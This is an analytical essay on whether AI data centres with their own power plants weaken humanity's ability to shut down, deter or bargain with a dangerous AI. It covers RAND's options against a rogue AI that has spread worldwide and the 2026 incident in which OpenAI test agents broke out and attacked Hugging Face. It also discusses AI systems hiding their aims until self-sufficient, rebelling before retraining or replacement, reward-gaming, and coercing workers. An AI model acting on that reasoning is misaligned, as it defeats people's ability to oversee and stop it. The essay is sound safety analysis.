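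People's bargaining position would probably weaken gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), a paper on machine industry in space, argues that dependence on human-controlled resources is a matter of degree and not permanent. Machines in space could gather bulky materials locally while importing complex, valuable parts from Earth. Similarly, AI systems on Earth might take over mining and construction while still needing people to make lithography machines and advanced chips.

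In that case, a fairly small number of specialists and the governments that regulate their employers would hold most of the remaining leverage. To keep it, those governments would have to slow automation in the factories where AI companies most want to expand production.

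## Whether needing people restrains a dangerous AI

AI systems still need people to fuel their power plants, repair their servers and make their chips. That need could protect people in three ways. In an emergency, people could stop a dangerous system by cutting off something it depends on. The prospect of being cut off might also deter a system from acting dangerously. Finally, people could bargain with a system by refusing to do the work it needs unless it met their terms. A private power plant directly weakens only one type of emergency stop, the grid cut-off. But it could also affect deterrence and bargaining, because both depend on people being able to withhold something.

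### Stopping a system that runs in many places

An emergency stop works without anyone having to understand why the system is misbehaving or persuade it of anything. Most of its effects are also reversible. If the alarm turns out to be false, the model is still in storage and the company has lost some revenue and computing time, so officials can reasonably act on incomplete evidence.

The task gets harder with every extra site. If officials have the same chance of stopping the system at each site, and each attempt is independent, then:

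chance of stopping every copy = (chance at one site) ^ (number of sites)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials have a 95 per cent chance of stopping a system at any one site. Their chance of stopping it at every site is 36 per cent if it runs at 20 sites, and less than 1 per cent if it runs at 100. If three of the 20 sites have their own power plants, and this lowers the chance at each of those to 80 per cent, the overall chance falls from 36 to 21 per cent. This example suggests that self-supply matters most while a system is at a few known sites. Once it has spread to hundreds, officials would probably fail anyway, and a single surviving copy could start spreading again.

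### RAND's options for an AI that has spread worldwide

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thinks a single data centre could be trivially easy to stop, is much less hopeful about stopping an AI that has copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might do alone and at short notice: set off electromagnetic pulses, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI to fight the rogue system. Vermeer assumes that the system is an imminent, catastrophic threat and can function without human maintainers. If it did need them, people could also stop maintaining it, but this would take effect slowly because many chips would keep working for years.

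The pulses would come from nuclear warheads exploding in space. A pulse induces high voltages in wires, which can burn out the electronics connected to them. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

(150 million km² × 10%) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Many computers might survive even that. A metal-clad building with no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck the power and communications that people need to survive and fight the AI, so they make sense only if they would hurt the AI more than they hurt humanity. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all these conditions could be met.

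Long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so the public grid would be badly exposed. A data centre with its own power plant next door might keep running while the towns around it lost power, unless the pulse also damaged the plant's controls or its gas supply. On-site power could therefore help a rogue AI survive this attack, but officials are very unlikely to launch it.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably wouldn't work either. One method is to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. If all twelve turned their servers off, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, when the copies held elsewhere expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to disrupt the routes that data takes between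 networks, but this would require control of many companies outside the United States.

Officials could also disconnect undersea cables and internet exchanges, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than a thousand exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over private links and satellites. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from each computer without using the internet to coordinate.

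The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One type of program would copy itself widely to use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these more likely to work, although nobody has built them and they might themselves escape control. Programs sent to delete the AI could have an important advantage, because defenders could run them on whole data centres while the AI might have to use machines it had broken into. In that case a self-powered site would help whichever side controlled it, and defenders might benefit from computers that kept running when the grid failed.

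Vermeer excludes power cuts at individual data centres from his analysis because they lack global reach. But he says that if officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse. His main conclusions are that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most because none of the three options looks reliable.

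### Deterrence

An off switch can matter even if nobody uses it. Suppose an AI system has goals of its own and is deciding whether to disobey. If being stopped is worth nothing to it, it will act only when:

(1 − q) × W > C

Here q is the chance that people stop the system, W is the value it places on success and C is the value it expects from continuing to cooperate. If success is worth twice as much as cooperation, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to hold the system back. If success is worth ten times as much, the chance must be 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the system weighs its prospects carefully, which real systems may not do.

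The main weakness of deterrence is that people can stop only what they notice:

q = chance that people notice in time × chance that they can then stop it

If people have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing, q is only 30 per cent even with a perfect off switch. Improving the switch from 90 per cent reliable to perfect would raise q by 3 percentage points, while doubling the chance of noticing, with the 90 per cent switch, would raise it by 27 points. A private power plant affects only the switch's reliability, and only partly, since people could still stop the system in other ways. For deterrence, companies would usually gain more from better monitoring than from a grid connection.

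A dangerous AI that hides its aims gives nobody a reason to cut its power. The threat of a cut-off may encourage it to hide them, because its safest plan is to behave well until it no longer depends on people. A system that is waiting looks the same from outside as a harmless one. Deterrence could still delay harmful action for years, which would be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to tell the two apart. If they didn't, companies would probably give the system more responsibility in the meantime, and it would be harder to stop when it did act.

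The threat of shutdown can also fail to deter a system that has little to lose. If its developers are about to retrain or replace it, the system may have almost nothing to lose and might rebel even with a small chance of success. A more reliable off switch would do little to change that. A developer could do more by giving the system a better alternative to rebellion, which an electricity company cannot do.

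### Bargaining power

An AI system that depends on human labour has a reason to keep people alive and, in the best case, to treat them well. Workers have used such dependence against human rulers. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off much of Iran's revenue and helped to bring down the Shah. Those workers knew whom they were opposing, acted together and were hard to replace. Without those conditions, being needed protects people much less, as in slave-owning societies, which depended on the labour of people who had almost no power to bargain.

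People who maintain an AI system may not know they have anything to bargain over. A mechanic who overhauls gas engines gets work orders and wages from a company. If an AI system had deceived that company's managers, or was writing the orders itself, the work would look the same to the mechanic. Workers would have to learn what they are supporting before they could strike over it, and many work for suppliers that never deal with the AI developer.

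A system with access to money could also pay people well. Holbrook and colleagues estimate revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $11 million an hour for a 1 GW site. A crew of 50 earning $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than an hour's revenue. Even at Thomas's much lower estimate, the site would earn the crew's annual wages in less than nine hours. A company, or an AI system acting through one, could double or triple their pay and still spend only a small fraction of the site's revenue on it.

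People's bargaining power over an AI depends largely on how many of them have to cooperate. If a task needs four particular people to agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four do is less than 1 per cent. If the AI needs only one helper from among 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing, it has an 87 per cent chance of finding one. People therefore have more bargaining power when a rare group, such as the engineers who service lithography machines, must work together than when anyone with common skills will do. Electricians and engine mechanics are closer to the second case, so the crew of a private power plant adds fairly little bargaining power.

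An AI that needs human workers could coerce them instead of paying them. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems could control the world while still needing human labour. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the necessary infrastructure, perhaps in secret. She concludes that people shouldn't wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient before taking measures to align and control it. A system that threatened workers would need some way to watch and punish them, which might itself require human helpers. That makes coercion harder, but human dictators have coerced people with the help of a loyal minority.

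### The owner's reasons to keep running

In most emergencies the owner is the person best placed to use people's leverage, and the owner also has the most to lose by using it. At $100 billion a year, stopping a gigawatt of computing for one day would cost about $274 million in revenue. Holbrook and colleagues put gross margins above 90 per cent, so most of that would be lost profit. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a one-day stop would prevent a disaster. On purely financial grounds, the stop is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost the company itself more than:

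$274 million ÷ 0.01 = $27.4 billion

A disaster could cost society far more than that and still cost the company less, because other people would bear most of the harm. The company might therefore keep the system running when the public would want it stopped. Using Thomas's lower revenue estimate, the threshold would be about $3 billion, and the cost of a serious accident might well exceed that. Fear of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers would also push the company to stop the system, as would the consciences of the people running it.

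This conflict exists wherever a data centre gets its electricity, but self-supply makes it a little worse. A company that has spent billions on a power plant has another reason to keep its site running, and outsiders have one fewer way to overrule the company. The plant's cost should affect the decision to keep running less than the revenue does, since the money is already spent.

### Losing control gradually

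People could also lose control without any AI system attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work, these institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if nobody intended it. Changes in one area could speed up changes in another, for instance if companies used their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

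This is the broadest version of the bargaining argument, and an off switch does little to address it, because there might be no single moment when anyone had a reason to use the switch. Each company would replace workers with cheaper AI systems, each government would welcome the tax revenue, and switching the systems off would become more disruptive every year as hospitals, banks and ministries came to rely on them.

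States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some of them depend little on their citizens' taxes and largely ignore their citizens' wishes. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. People might similarly keep their influence over an automated economy if they secured it early, through votes, shares or a legal claim on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing as a description of how people could lose influence than as a prediction that they will.

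Private power plants probably contribute slightly to this process. A data centre that draws on the public grid affects its neighbours' electricity bills and needs a utility's cooperation, which gives residents and regulators some leverage. They have less over an off-grid site once it has its permits. But people get far more of their influence from their work and votes, which don't depend on how a data centre gets its electricity.

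### What physical needs add

A good reply to many of these objections is that needing people slows an AI system down and leaves records. A system that needs only software can act as fast as its software allows, but one that also needs fuel, repair crews and new chips has to place orders, sign contracts and persuade people. An accountant may question a payment, or a technician may mention an odd instruction to a colleague. Even a system that could overcome each of these obstacles might have to spend months preparing, which gives people more time to notice.

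Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that a near-term model trying to take over the world would be taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and that people could detect the attempt by watching for those steps. Investigators might look for unexplained purchases of servers, payments to contractors nobody remembers hiring, or attempts to take over a robot factory.

AI companies already buy servers, turbines and robots in large quantities. A dangerous system inside one of them might not need to buy anything unusual, because its owners would be building what it needed for their own reasons. Physical needs are therefore much more likely to expose a system that has escaped and is trying to set up on its own than one that is waiting inside a growing company for a chance to act.

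More suppliers and mechanics deal with a self-powered site than with one that buys electricity, so more people could notice something wrong. But these people mostly see the generators, not what the AI is doing, and their contracts may be in place years before anything goes wrong. The extra chance of noticing a problem is probably worth less than the lost ability to cut the power, in the few cases where either would matter.

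### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident tests some of these arguments because the agents did real damage that nobody had asked for. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test and showed no sign of planning to take over anything.

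All the known harm was to computer systems. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents did much of this on machines in other companies' buildings, using those companies' electricity. Cutting power to OpenAI's computers would have stopped the model, but Hugging Face would still have had to clean up its servers.

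Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed the agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was.

Hugging Face responded to the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system and responded to it, largely with the help of its own AI. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. That day OpenAI began stopping the test runs that were still active, and the next day it linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

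| Question | Answer in the July incident |
|---|---|
| Where did the harm occur? | On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's research systems and a few accounts elsewhere |
| Who noticed? | An OpenAI team in late May, in part; then Hugging Face; then OpenAI's security staff on 19 July |
| Who stopped it? | Hugging Face on its own servers, and OpenAI at the source |
| How? | Through software and security measures |
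| Did electricity supply play a part? | Neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions it |

For at least three days, then, Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it, but OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents. During that time, no outside official would have known which data centre to disconnect. Tracing the attack in July took longer than stopping it on Hugging Face's own servers. The same problem came up in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and found that working out who was behind it was a key need.

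The incident also offers some weak evidence about deterrence. In the reasoning OpenAI published, some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. No agent mentions the risk of losing power in the quoted passages. Many agents kept attacking for days after finding the answer they needed, because they were wrong about how the test would be marked. A threat may not work well on a system that misjudges its own interests so badly. These were selected excerpts, however, and a more capable system might judge its interests better.

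OpenAI has since required automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use software tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is far quicker than waiting for a site to run out of diesel. The company says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack, so this is an optimistic test of how the monitor would handle something new.

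Outside evidence is limited. According to Fortune (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the break-in but not the warnings in May or OpenAI's response from 19 July. Most of what is public about who noticed the agents and who stopped them therefore comes from the companies.

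### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI also paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for caution, early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned training run of that type was still on hold in late August.

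Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The company told Axios that pausing some training environments gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and better isolate its tests (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause for safety as long as it followed its safeguards.

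Both companies stopped work that earned them money only indirectly. OpenAI says the July events did not affect its products, and it had never intended to release the research model it shut down. The pauses show that AI companies will accept delays and engineering costs after a serious scare, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would switch off a popular model that earned millions of dollars an hour, especially if the danger was uncertain and competitors kept running theirs.

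In these cases the owners still controlled their systems and were willing to stop them, so the systems' source of electricity would have made no difference.

### When a site's own power plant changes the outcome

A private power plant makes a difference only if cutting off grid power would otherwise have worked. That limits it to emergencies in which five conditions hold: officials know where the system is running, it cannot move elsewhere, its owner cannot or will not stop it, the police cannot get in quickly, and officials have the legal power to cut off the electricity but no equally quick way to stop the fuel. If each condition held in half of all emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in one in 32. The true figure could be much higher or lower, but it is probably small.

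| Scenario | Could a grid cut-off help? | Does the site's own plant change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner notices and stops the system | It isn't needed | No |
| The system hides its aims | No, because nobody has a reason to use it | No |
| Nobody knows where the system is running | No | No |
| Copies run at hundreds of sites | Barely | Hardly ever |
| People lose influence gradually | No, because there is no single emergency | Slightly, by reducing local leverage |
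| A finished model runs on a few servers at one site | Only slowly, because backup fuel could last for months | Rarely |
| A large training run needs one whole site, and its owner refuses to stop | Yes, within days | Yes, if officials can't stop the fuel in time |

The last row is the clearest case. Suppose a company is ten days from finishing a training run that needs all of a 1 GW campus. A court has ordered it to stop because tests suggest the finished model would be dangerous, but the company refuses and its guards have blocked the gates. If the site normally uses the grid and stores three days of diesel, the utility can cut off its grid power while police stop fuel tankers on the public road. The run would then end after three days, with seven days of work left. Switching off half the computers to save fuel would gain the company little, because the run would take about twice as long.

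If the same campus had its own gas plant and the same diesel reserve, opening the breaker would have no effect, and officials would have to get the gas valve closed. If they managed this within seven days, the diesel would run out before the model was finished. If the legal arguments took longer, the company would complete the model. With enough solar panels and batteries, there would be no valve to close, and officials could stop the run only by entering the site. The power plant changes the outcome, but so would a law that let officials close the valve on the first day.

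This case is unlikely in a country with working courts and police, since few companies would use guards to keep out the police. It is more plausible if the system has deceived the managers into thinking the order is fake, or if the site is in a country whose government supports the company.

Once the model is finished, the source of power matters much less. The diesel that runs a 1 GW campus for three days contains enough energy to run a 1 MW section of it for about eight years. The fuel would spoil and the generators would need repairs long before then, but the site could easily outlast the emergency whether or not it had its own power plant. The company could also send copies of the model elsewhere within hours.

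The July attack shows that an on-site power plant can make little difference in practice. Even if OpenAI's computers had depended entirely on the grid, and the local utility had been ready to disconnect them on request, nobody had linked the attack to OpenAI before 20 July, so the utility would have had no reason to act until then. OpenAI had already begun stopping the agents on 19 July.
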